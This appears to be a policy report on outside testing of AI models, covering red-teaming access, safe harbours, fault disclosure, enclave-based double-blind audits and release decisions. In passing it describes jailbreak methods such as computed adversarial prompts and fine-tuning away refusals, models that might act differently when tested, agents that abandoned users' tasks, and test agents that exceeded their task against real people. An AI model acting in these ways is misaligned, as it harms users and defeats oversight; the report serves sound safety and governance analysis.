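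Prompting a model can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Casper, Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. A tester who can only type could find nothing in a thousand conversations and still not know whether the next one would show the fault. A tester who can read the values the model computes internally could check whether they differ between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use those values to distinguish the two groups, the model probably can't be treating them differently.

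Testers who can only prompt a system also have trouble telling which safeguard stopped a request. When a commercial chatbot declines, a filter may have caught the question, the model may have refused, or the website may have cut off the answer. A flaw in each safeguard would need a different fix, and only the first two safeguards would affect customers who use the programming interface.

But testing only inputs and outputs has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum that an informative audit needs. The tester examines the system that people actually use, can repeat the test cheaply, and does not need to understand how the model works. It also carries less risk of leaking the model. Such testing is often enough to find out whether a product treats its users badly.

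Fine-tuning is more useful for judging what a malicious user could do, which is why OpenAI used it on gpt-oss before release. Anyone with the hardware can now run that kind of test on the published weights. But testers don't always need the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that several demonstrations of how fine-tuning removes safeguards used the companies' own fine-tuning interfaces. An interface can therefore be enough to discover this weakness, and keeping the weights private doesn't by itself prevent the misuse.

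Access to the weights matters most for attacks that depend on calculation. Someone with the weights can calculate how a small change to a prompt would alter the chance of a harmful answer, instead of guessing. The resulting text often looks like nonsense, so a person would be very unlikely to type it by accident. Casper, Ezell and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were calculated this way on an open model. Neither company's interface would have allowed these calculations. Open weights therefore exposed a weakness in closed models, but attackers could have used the same method.

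Open models may no longer reveal as much about closed ones. In the late-2025 contest, attacks that worked on the more vulnerable models rarely worked on the strongest. But people wrote those attacks, and ones computed by an algorithm might carry over better.

Open weights also let outsiders study a capable model's internal workings without asking permission. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Such research might help detect prompt injection. In the prompt injection contests, the winning attacks left no trace in the agent's final answer, which is usually all that users see. Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether a detector that reads the model's internal values could still detect them. Outsiders can try to build one for an open-weight model, but for most closed models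 they would need the company's help.

Researchers who examined widely used public data sets found hateful material and images of child abuse that their compilers had overlooked. Prompting or inspecting a model would not have uncovered some of these problems. Such checks are mostly impossible for recent models, because even open-weight developers rarely publish their training data. Documents can also show whether a developer knew about a fault and how it responded.

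Outside assessors of closed models can still do little more than prompt them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that their access is often limited to a programming interface and depends on the developer's discretion, while access to internal values, source code or training data is "highly limited". Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels, each giving more access to the model and more information about it than the last. They suggest reserving the highest level for cases such as when a model is far more capable than its predecessors, or when the decision to release it depends on the assessment. That seems sensible, since white-box access takes the developer more effort and exposes more secrets.

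### Rules that deter testers

Testers with enough access may still hesitate to use it, because the leading companies' terms of service forbid much of what red-teaming requires, such as getting round a model's refusals. The rules are meant for malicious users, but a company can also apply them to researchers.

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. In the most public case, Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who had shown what he called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company also blocked payment cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

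Researchers also worry about lawsuits. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use their computers without authorisation, and copyright law restricts breaking technical protections. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

The effect on research is hard to measure, because people who gave up leave no record. Longpre and colleagues rely on informal discussions among researchers who carried on, which they say skews their sample. These researchers described choosing milder topics over ones they thought more important, and sharing findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could safely publish. Many tested Meta's Llama 2 because nobody can suspend an account for running a downloaded model. Open weights attract testers partly for legal reasons,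 even when a closed model with millions of users would be more important to test.

The 2024 paper proposes a safe harbour consisting of two commitments by companies. The legal commitment is a promise not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows the company's disclosure policy. The technical commitment is a promise not to penalise researchers' accounts, with independent review of research proposals and an appeals process for suspensions. In return, researchers would report faults promptly, avoid harming users, and usually keep the details confidential for up to 90 days. The company would not decide alone what counts as good faith.

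Attackers might pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were, so a malicious user would not qualify when their conduct was judged afterwards. This works well for faults such as bias or flattery, but badly if the "researcher" has already obtained instructions for a weapon, because a later judgment can't undo that. Longpre and colleagues also suggest that universities and non-profits could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. That would make it harder for companies to favour friendly testers, but would not help someone like the Melbourne lawyer, who would have to depend on the appeals process.

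Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft, though the exact scope was unclear. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for finding software flaws, published a standard promise that organisations can adopt for good-faith AI research. CyberScoop reports that it covers AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security. Adoption is voluntary, so the promise helps only researchers who test the systems of organisations that have adopted it.

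Governments have mostly encouraged testing without protecting testers. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and a model's biased or dangerous answers may not count as a security flaw. The European Union's code of practice includes external evaluation, but this mainly helps organisations that a developer has agreed to work with. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on advanced AI and found that none offered a safe harbour for a related activity, security research done with the help of AI.

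### Where a finding goes

Testers who find a fault need to know where to report it. OpenAI invites the public to report "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and pays for some of them. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 in November. A tester who finds a way to steal customers' data therefore knows where to report it and may be well paid. A chatbot that encourages self-harm is at least as serious a problem, but it fits these categories less well.

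The bigger gap is in reporting weaknesses that affect several companies. The group of attacks that worked on nine models exposed a weakness that several developers shared. A lone researcher who found it would have to contact each developer separately, under different rules and with no assurance of a reply. Telling only one developer would leave the others exposed, and publishing the weakness would alert all of them at once but also inform attackers.

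Gray Swan's contests partly solve this problem. The organisers gave each partner company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the British and American government institutes. The contest included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but the partners named in the paper are all American companies. A permanent channel, perhaps run by one of those institutes, would do more if it were open to any tester and any developer. It would have to be very secure, because a store of unrepaired faults in every major model would be an obvious target for thieves.

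### Why a model fault is not like a software bug

Advocates of wider red-teaming often compare fixing AI models to fixing conventional software, but the comparison holds only in part. In conventional software, a researcher reports a bug, a programmer corrects the code, and users install the new version. The programmer can then usually confirm that the bug is gone.

Developers can make models harder to attack. Fredrikson recalls that in Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, clever testers could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day, and says that models have improved substantially since. When Dziemian and colleagues tried the same attacks on two generations of Google's model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a larger improvement measured by Anthropic, with the success rate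 of browser attacks falling from 49.36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6. The same paper reports 40 attempts against recent models using handwritten copies of several published techniques, and none succeeded. That is encouraging, but if the true success rate were 7%, 40 attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty, and handwritten copies may be weaker than the original attacks.

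These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from outside testers. Anthropic proposed the late-2025 contest and received its results, which may well have helped, but the company also does a lot of its own testing and training.

Unlike a software bug, a model fault is probabilistic. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time, three retests will all fail one time in eight, even if the developer has changed nothing. A developer therefore has to run many trials to know whether a repair worked, and should also try reworded versions of the attack.

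Developers also can't fix these failures by correcting a faulty line of code. They usually train the model on examples of the failure, which may teach it to avoid those examples and little else. Training can also cause new problems. Zorz describes agents that learned to stop work whenever they met suspicious text, which defeated the attack but left the user's task undone. The researchers in that report avoided this by training their agents to check whether each action served the user's request. Ready-made attacks then almost never worked, and one of the agents completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. But attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still got through in up to 10% of the hardest cases.

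Some faults are easier to contain than to repair. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses its actions. A hijacked agent is much less dangerous if it cannot send money without the user's approval. These measures protect users well against attacks, but they do nothing to stop a user who wants the model's harmful knowledge.

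The comparison with software is weakest for models that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new faults in the smaller version. The findings could improve later models but not the copies people already had. Publishing a fault is also riskier when nobody can repair every copy. Gray Swan's organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen because none of them worked on any closed model they tested. Those attacks may still work on every unprotected copy of the Qwen version they targeted.

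Whether users adopt a fix depends largely on whom the fault hurts. A business whose Qwen agent could be hijacked has good reason to install a newer version, and because it has the weights, it can also retrain its copy or add a filter without waiting for Alibaba. But if the fault is that the model will help plan an attack, would-be attackers will keep the old version.

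## Testing a model without handing it over

Outsiders can test a downloaded model however they like, but its developer can never take it back. If the developer keeps the weights and runs outsiders' questions on its own servers, it can usually see them. It might then train its next model on those questions, on purpose or by accident, and that model would do well on the test without being any safer. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study of 31 models that found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation does not reliably protect either side's secrets, and that the evaluators' secrets have received particularly little attention.

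### Structured transparency

Ideally, the tester would learn only what the test is meant to show, and the developer would keep the weights and never see the questions. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce rules about who may learn what, when, and how they may use it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

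They describe three obstacles to this. The first is that anyone who receives information can copy it and pass it on. The second is that it is hard to share one fact without others, as when a barman who only needs to know a customer's age sees the whole driving licence. The third is that an inspector who looks at everything on the public's behalf could also misuse it. A developer that gave a tester its weights to show that a model is safe would face all three problems.

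In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to outside scrutiny of advanced models and to checking that a company's deployed model is the one auditors approved. The table shows what the five parts of structured transparency mean for an audit.

| Part | What it means in an audit |
|---|---|
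| Input privacy | The tester cannot see the weights, and the developer cannot see the questions |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work back from the result to the weights or the questions |
| Input verification | The tester can confirm which model took the test |
| Output verification | Both sides can confirm that the result came from running the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change these rules alone |

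### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers to 500 secret questions. The procedure below mostly follows *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

1. The developer fixes a fingerprint of the weights, and the auditor fixes one of the questions and the scoring program.
2. One of them rents a machine and starts an enclave on it, running software that both have inspected. In the version by Trask, Messing and colleagues, this party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
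3. Both check the enclave's attestation. It includes a fresh encryption key that exists only inside this enclave, so anything they encrypt with it can be read only there.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The enclave decrypts both and computes their fingerprints.
5. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which the test program cannot interfere with the rest of the software.
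6. The enclave releases one agreed result, such as "12 harmful answers out of 500", and signs it together with the two fingerprints. The signed result goes into a public log, and the enclave erases everything else.

The parties may also want to hide some of their code. A developer's code for running its model can contain trade secrets, and an auditor's scoring code can reveal what the test is looking for. But if neither side can read the other's code, either side's code might contain an instruction to send everything out. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code on condition that those parts use only functions from an approved list, which includes operations such as adding two tables of numbers but none that can contact the network. Each side can also supply a fake version of its model or test, so that the other can write compatible code.

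### What each side could still cheat on

The signed result shows which model passed the test, but a company could serve its customers another one. Schnabl and colleagues address this by also running customers' conversations in an enclave that starts only if the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log, though few companies serve their models that way. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) suggests letting users challenge the company to prove, with a zero-knowledge proof, that a particular answer came from the audited weights. If the company used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The fingerprint should also cover the filters and standing instructions around the model, since a company could change these and considerably alter the product's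 behaviour without touching the weights.

A developer could also test many versions in secret and publish only the best result. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention a leading company that tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and published the top scorer. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about one point (one standard deviation), the best score will be about two points too high on average. The log can prevent this if the enclave records every test before it starts, because an unpublished result then leaves a visible gap.

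The auditor could choose unfair questions or grade the answers badly, and the secrecy that protects the questions makes this hard to notice. In its guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks evaluators to give enough information for others to understand and trust their results. A single score from a secret test is not enough. The auditor could show the questions to a neutral third party, or publish some of them once they are too old to reuse.

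A dishonest auditor could also try to use the result to leak the weights. A score from 0 to 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries about 9 bits. A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, contains 32 billion bits, so the auditor would need more than three billion such scores to copy it. Restricting the output to one small number therefore protects the weights very well, even if the auditor's code is malicious.

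None of this helps if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. An enclave guarantees that the agreed test ran on the agreed model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave the same way in use.

### What the trials have shown

The table covers five trials. The first four used enclaves, and the last used zero-knowledge proofs.

| Trial | Model | Test | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
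| OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2, as a stand-in | 5 rows of a public biology data set | 28 minutes, of which 71 seconds was transfer and computing | Not given |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three tests | 1.84 tokens a second | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
| Google, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused prompts from the AILuminate safety test | Not given | Not given |
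| Google, OpenMined and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore | Not given | Not given |
| South and colleagues, 2024 | A 250,000-weight language model | A sample of programming problems | 46 minutes to prove one token | Not given |

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 enclave trial, a rehearsal that involved nothing secret. The trial tested whether two organisations could agree on a joint computation and approve it. They did, but discussion and approval took almost 27 minutes for little more than one minute of work, even with everyone on the same call. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

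Schnabl and colleagues provide the only prices. They ran a compressed model in Amazon enclaves, which use ordinary processors and no GPU. This cost about 48 times as much as running the uncompressed model on a GPU with no enclave, which cost $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. Their summary gives a factor of 21.7, but that compares ordinary processors with a GPU before adding the cost of the enclave, which roughly doubled the price. A test with 500 answers of 100 tokens each would still cost only about $2.90 and take about seven and a half hours. Compression seems to have had little effect on safety, since the model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of one test's prompts in the enclave and 2.6% without compression, or 12 answers against 13. It did lower the model's accuracy on general knowledge.

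GPU enclaves should be much faster, but estimates of their overhead differ widely. Schnabl and colleagues expected a finished system to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use, whereas OpenMined relies on an Nvidia figure of less than 5% extra. Google's 2026 trials used an H100 enclave and could have settled this, but the joint report gives no timings.

The 2026 trials were the first in which both sides had something real to protect. AVERI, an independent evaluation institute, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety test made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the model frontier-class, but it is a small model from an older generation that runs on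 a single GPU.

The trials also depended on trusting Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. Google owned the model, the data centre and the service that signed and checked the attestation. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in openly inspectable parts, so AVERI accepted it unseen. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published code. Enclaves are supposed to protect a user unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company was also the party that was not supposed to see the questions. Google also had physical access to the machines, which the three 2025 attacks described earlier exploit. The 2024 trial separated these roles better, because the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud. Google probably had no wish to cheat, and the trials show that a large developer will put a commercial model into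 such a system. They are weak evidence that the system would stop a developer that did want to cheat. People from the participating organisations also wrote the joint report, which lists Trask under both Google and OpenMined.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a cloud company, but South and colleagues' version took 46 minutes to prove a one-token answer from a model far too small to be useful. At that rate, proving the answers to 500 multiple-choice questions would take 16 days on one machine. South and colleagues suggested giving the answer at once and proving it later, and proving many tokens in parallel. The newer system zkLLMPoT, described earlier, can prove a score for a model 52,000 times larger in about a twentieth of the time. But these proofs do not hide the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them. The auditor can keep the questions secret until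 the developer has committed to the weights, but needs new ones for the next model.

No leading developer seems to use enclaves or proofs for routine outside testing as of late 2026. Isaac and colleagues describe Google's effort as a pilot. The usual safeguards are contracts and promises not to record test prompts, under arrangements such as the US AI Safety Institute's (now CAISI's) 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Money is no longer the main obstacle. A grant record on Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* shows $10.9 million over two years for OpenMined's work on such evaluations. Trask, Messing and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles, as the 2024 trial also suggested. Model size will be the next difficulty.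 A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would fill 25 H100s before it processed any text, and the timing of traffic between so many enclaves might reveal something about the model.

### Beyond a fixed test

A fixed test suits an enclave because both sides can approve everything in advance. That is harder with red-teaming, where the tester reads each answer before deciding what to ask next. Longer outputs can also leak more. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token can carry up to 17 bits and a 500-token answer up to 8,500. Malicious code could hide pieces of the weights in such answers and copy the compressed 8-billion-weight model in about four million of them, compared with three billion test scores. Even without malicious code, the tester could train an imitation of the model on its answers.

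The more immediate danger is that testers may learn something harmful from the model's answers. In Google's trial with AVERI, a person still had to judge the output, so AVERI's staff decrypted and evaluated the model's answers. If the model had given working instructions for making a weapon, the staff would have had them. Three kinds of restriction could limit this danger, but each makes the tester's work harder.

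An output limit lets the tester see only a grade. A second model inside the enclave could classify each answer as dangerous or harmless. The tester never receives the dangerous text, but also cannot see when an attack nearly worked or when the grader made a mistake. If 1% of answers are dangerous and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, the tested model will look about three times as dangerous as it is. The two sides can measure the grader's error rate beforehand on examples with known answers, but that rate may not hold for answers produced by a new kind of attack.

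A query budget limits how many questions a tester may ask. It works well against copying, because imitating a model takes a great many answers. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude had collected more than 16 million exchanges. A tester needs about 30,000 attempts, roughly one five-hundredth as many, to have a 95% chance of finding an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts. A budget could therefore allow thorough testing and still hinder copying. It does little to keep people from getting dangerous knowledge, since a single answer may be enough, and a small budget would mostly keep testers from finding rare faults.

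In human review, someone reads each answer before the tester gets it. A specialist can remove the two dangerous lines from a page about pathogens and leave the rest, which a yes-or-no grader cannot do. But review is slow. The persistent attackers described earlier rewrote their text about 250 times, so at two minutes per answer, reviewing one such attempt would take more than eight hours. The reviewer also sees both the questions and the dangerous answers, and structured transparency was supposed to make that kind of inspector unnecessary. If the reviewer worked for the developer, the test would no longer be secret.

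Fine-tuning suits an enclave better than conversation does. Schnabl and colleagues note that it could be part of the step that prepares a model for the audit. An auditor could supply examples that train away the model's refusals, measure what the altered model can do, and let the enclave erase it. This would reveal abilities hidden behind refusals without anyone receiving an unguarded model. The auditor would also need to know how often the altered model still refused, because if fine-tuning failed to remove the refusals, the results would look the same as those of a model with no hidden abilities.

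Inspecting a model's internal values leaks much more than reading its answers. For every token, Llama-3.1-8B computes a list of 4,096 numbers at the end of each of its 32 layers. At 16 bits each, these come to about 2 million bits, more than 100,000 times as many as the token itself carries. The values can stay in the enclave if the tester has a precise question. In the earlier example of a model that might treat conservative and liberal users differently, the tester could train a classifier on the internal values inside the enclave and take out only its accuracy. But researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they look at the values. They would have to submit each new idea as a program for approval. At the 2024 trial's pace, twenty such steps would take nine hours of joint meetings.

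Training data is easier to handle, because a search can return only a count. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with OpenMined on a demonstration in which outside evaluators query a non-public training data set. A tester could count the documents that mention a particular toxin without reading any of them.

### Choosing trusted people instead

Developers can also restrict who gets access and let those people see everything. This is closer to the structured access Shevlane proposed in 2022, in which the developer keeps the weights and can withdraw permission.

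The largest access programmes of 2026 concern hacking. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Project Glasswing served organisations that secure the most critical software, while the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security professionals looser restrictions. In October, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three tiers, all of which include a Mythos model. OpenAI also has a trusted-access programme for security work.

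The model reserved for the trusted group may differ little from the public one, as with Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports that Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, without Fable's cyber and biology safeguards. The two cost the same, so price does not restrict access to Mythos.

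| Route to Mythos 5.2 | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program | Approved security organisations |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved biomedical research organisations |
| Claude Security | Anthropic's Enterprise customers |
| None | Organisations doing general software or office work |

These programmes select people to use the model for defence or research, not to test it. A security team may come across faults in Mythos, but a psychologist who wants to study whether it manipulates lonely people has no obvious way to get access. The Melbourne lawyer who did so well in Gray Swan's contests would probably not qualify as a security professional. Nationality has mattered too. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports that the US government approved access for "trusted" American organisations when it allowed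 Mythos 5 to return in June, two weeks after ordering Anthropic to suspend access.

For open-ended work, vetting testers is better than using an enclave, because a trusted tester can read the answers, follow a hunch and use the model on real software. But each organisation given access adds some risk. If each of 100 organisations independently had a 1% chance of misusing its access or losing it to a thief within a year, the chance of at least one such incident would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic could close the account, but it could not retrieve what a thief had already learned.

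Well-intentioned experts can also cause harm. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes an incident that the institute disclosed in August. The institute had given AI agents internet access during a hacking test, to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. An enclave with no network connection would have prevented these actions but made the test less realistic.

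A developer could combine the two approaches by letting almost anyone submit a fixed test to an enclave that returns only a score, while reserving readable answers to dangerous questions for vetted people. The lawyer could then show that an attack works without learning anything hazardous from it, and a vetted specialist could find out how serious the fault is.

### Who chooses the tests

Enclaves can hide a test's questions from the developer, but the developer can still refuse the test. In the procedure used for Gemini, code runs only after both sides approve it and agree who will receive the result. A developer could approve a friendly auditor and indefinitely delay an inconvenient one, and the attestation would still be valid for every test that took place. The joint report on the Gemini trials contains no scores, so it shows that Google permitted two tests but not how the model performed.

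Governments, rather than developers, sometimes decide who gets access to a model. The suspension of June 2026 covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US commerce secretary cleared the partial return of Mythos, while Fable stayed restricted. By October a newer Fable model was generally available. A government may be less inclined than a company to protect a product's reputation, but it has its own interests, and foreign researchers or domestic critics may find it no easier to persuade.

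Bluemke and colleagues propose giving several outside parties, such as funders and groups that represent vulnerable people, a share of control over a sensitive model, so that it is available only for research they have all approved. This protects against misuse but gives each party a veto. Suppose three parties each have an independent 50% chance of approving an awkward but legitimate test. The test goes ahead 12.5% of the time if all three must agree, 50% if two are enough, and 87.5% if any one can authorise it. Requiring fewer approvals would also make it easier for a dangerous test to get through.

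The number of approvals a test needs could depend on what leaves the enclave. If only a score comes out, one recognised body's approval should be enough, because the tester gains nothing that would help an attacker. Tests that release readable answers about weapons justify requiring all three to approve. The developer would keep the right to object that a test would leak its weights, and a regulator could settle such disputes. If the public log also recorded every refused request and the reason, people could see when a developer turned away its critics.

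## Weighing wider testing against wider misuse

Anyone deciding how widely to share a model has to weigh the faults that outsiders would find against the harm that some of them would do. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which can give different answers about the same model. A useful test case is a model that finds software flaws far better than anything already published, as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic was restricting access to it to give the software industry time to prepare, and that the company expected similar abilities to spread soon.

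### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
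3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models make the harm worse.
5. Judge how easily the defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers already had free tools for these searches, and there was no evidence that any of them had successfully used an open model instead. A closed model was not clearly safer, because its provider would struggle to tell an attacker's search from a defender's. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. The method doesn't always support release, since Kapoor and colleagues also found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open image models had made much easier to produce.

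The low rating for flaw-finding was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption no longer looks safe. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working by itself, had found several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Open-weight models were well behind at the time, so publishing Mythos Preview in April would have added a lot of risk. By September it would have added less, because anyone could download GLM-5.3, which nearly matched it on one test of attack-writing.

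The answer therefore depends on what other developers have already published. If ten developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully say that its release added little, although the ten together added a lot. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reject this defence, along with the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good rule for a capability that nobody has published yet, but it is less convincing once anyone can download an equivalent model, because withholding another one then protects almost nobody.

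Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks and cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain only if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. The biggest gains go to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For a flaw-finding model, these are probably criminal groups with a few good programmers. A major intelligence agency can develop something similar itself. A beginner may not know what to do with a flaw, although a model that also carried out the attack would help beginners too.

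Publishing a flaw helps defenders if a good repair exists and reaches the people who need it. Programmers can often patch software within weeks, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Social habits are also hard to change. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Because AI misuse often exploits habits like this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do net harm more often than publishing software flaws does.

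By this reasoning, a flaw-finding model is one of the better candidates for release, because the weaknesses it exposes are in software. But publishing the model lets everybody find thousands of flaws at once, which leaves defenders with far more to repair than publishing a single flaw does. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the programme's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws and were now limited by how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them, rather than by how fast they could find them. Lambert expects the exponential rise in disclosed flaws to take a long time to level off.

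If repair is the bottleneck, giving the model to more people to search for flaws mainly adds to the repair backlog, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. This favours restricting access at first and widening it as repairs catch up. In the meantime, a developer can still be fairly open about what it has found. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic commitment to the details, so it can prove later what it knew without helping attackers now.

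### Other ways to get the benefits

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* considers other ways to achieve what people hope to gain by publishing a model. For the flaw-finding model, the main purposes and alternatives might be as follows.

| Purpose | Alternative to publishing the weights | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing important software | Access for chosen maintainers and security teams | Small projects that nobody chose |
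| Finding the model's own faults | Public contests and private audits | Attacks that testers can only calculate from the weights |
| Studying how the model works | Research on the developer's servers | Work that the developer doesn't permit |
| Limiting the developer's power | Outside control over who gets access | Independence from whoever has that control |

The alternatives serve the first three purposes reasonably well but do much less for the last, because a developer or regulator that can withdraw an attacker's access can also do this to a critic.

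In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a model should be only as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeded an agreed danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict who may use their records. A wider group could work with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release in any of these ways, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

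The flaw-finding model would clearly belong in a restricted tier, but letting researchers download it seems unwise. Kapoor and colleagues argue that limits on who may have a model's weights are hard to enforce, citing Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. If Anthropic had instead sent them all the weights, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would have been about 87%. For a model this dangerous, access through the developer's servers is much safer.

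Özcan et al. and Kapoor et al. also differ on the burden of proof. Özcan et al. want credible evidence that a developer can manage a model's risks before it publishes the model. Kapoor et al. look for evidence that publication adds risk, and they found the analysis incomplete in six of the seven misuse studies they surveyed. When evidence is thin, as it usually is for a new model, Özcan et al.'s approach favours waiting, while Kapoor et al.'s gives little reason to wait.

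### A worked example

None of these methods determines how many people to admit. The simple calculation below uses invented figures to show what that number depends on.

Imagine that a model has 20 faults. Each tester has a 0.02 chance of finding any given fault, and repairing a fault saves 1 unit of harm. Each person admitted also adds 0.01 units of expected harm, because he or she might misuse the model or let someone else into it. The nth tester is useful only for finding faults that the previous n − 1 testers all missed, so the expected benefit of admitting that tester is

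20 × 0.02 × 0.98^(n−1) = 0.4 × 0.98^(n−1).

The first tester adds 0.4 units of benefit, 40 times the harm, and the hundredth adds 0.054. The 183rd is the last worth admitting, because each later tester adds less benefit than the 0.01 units of harm. Together, these 183 testers find 19.5 of the 20 faults on average.

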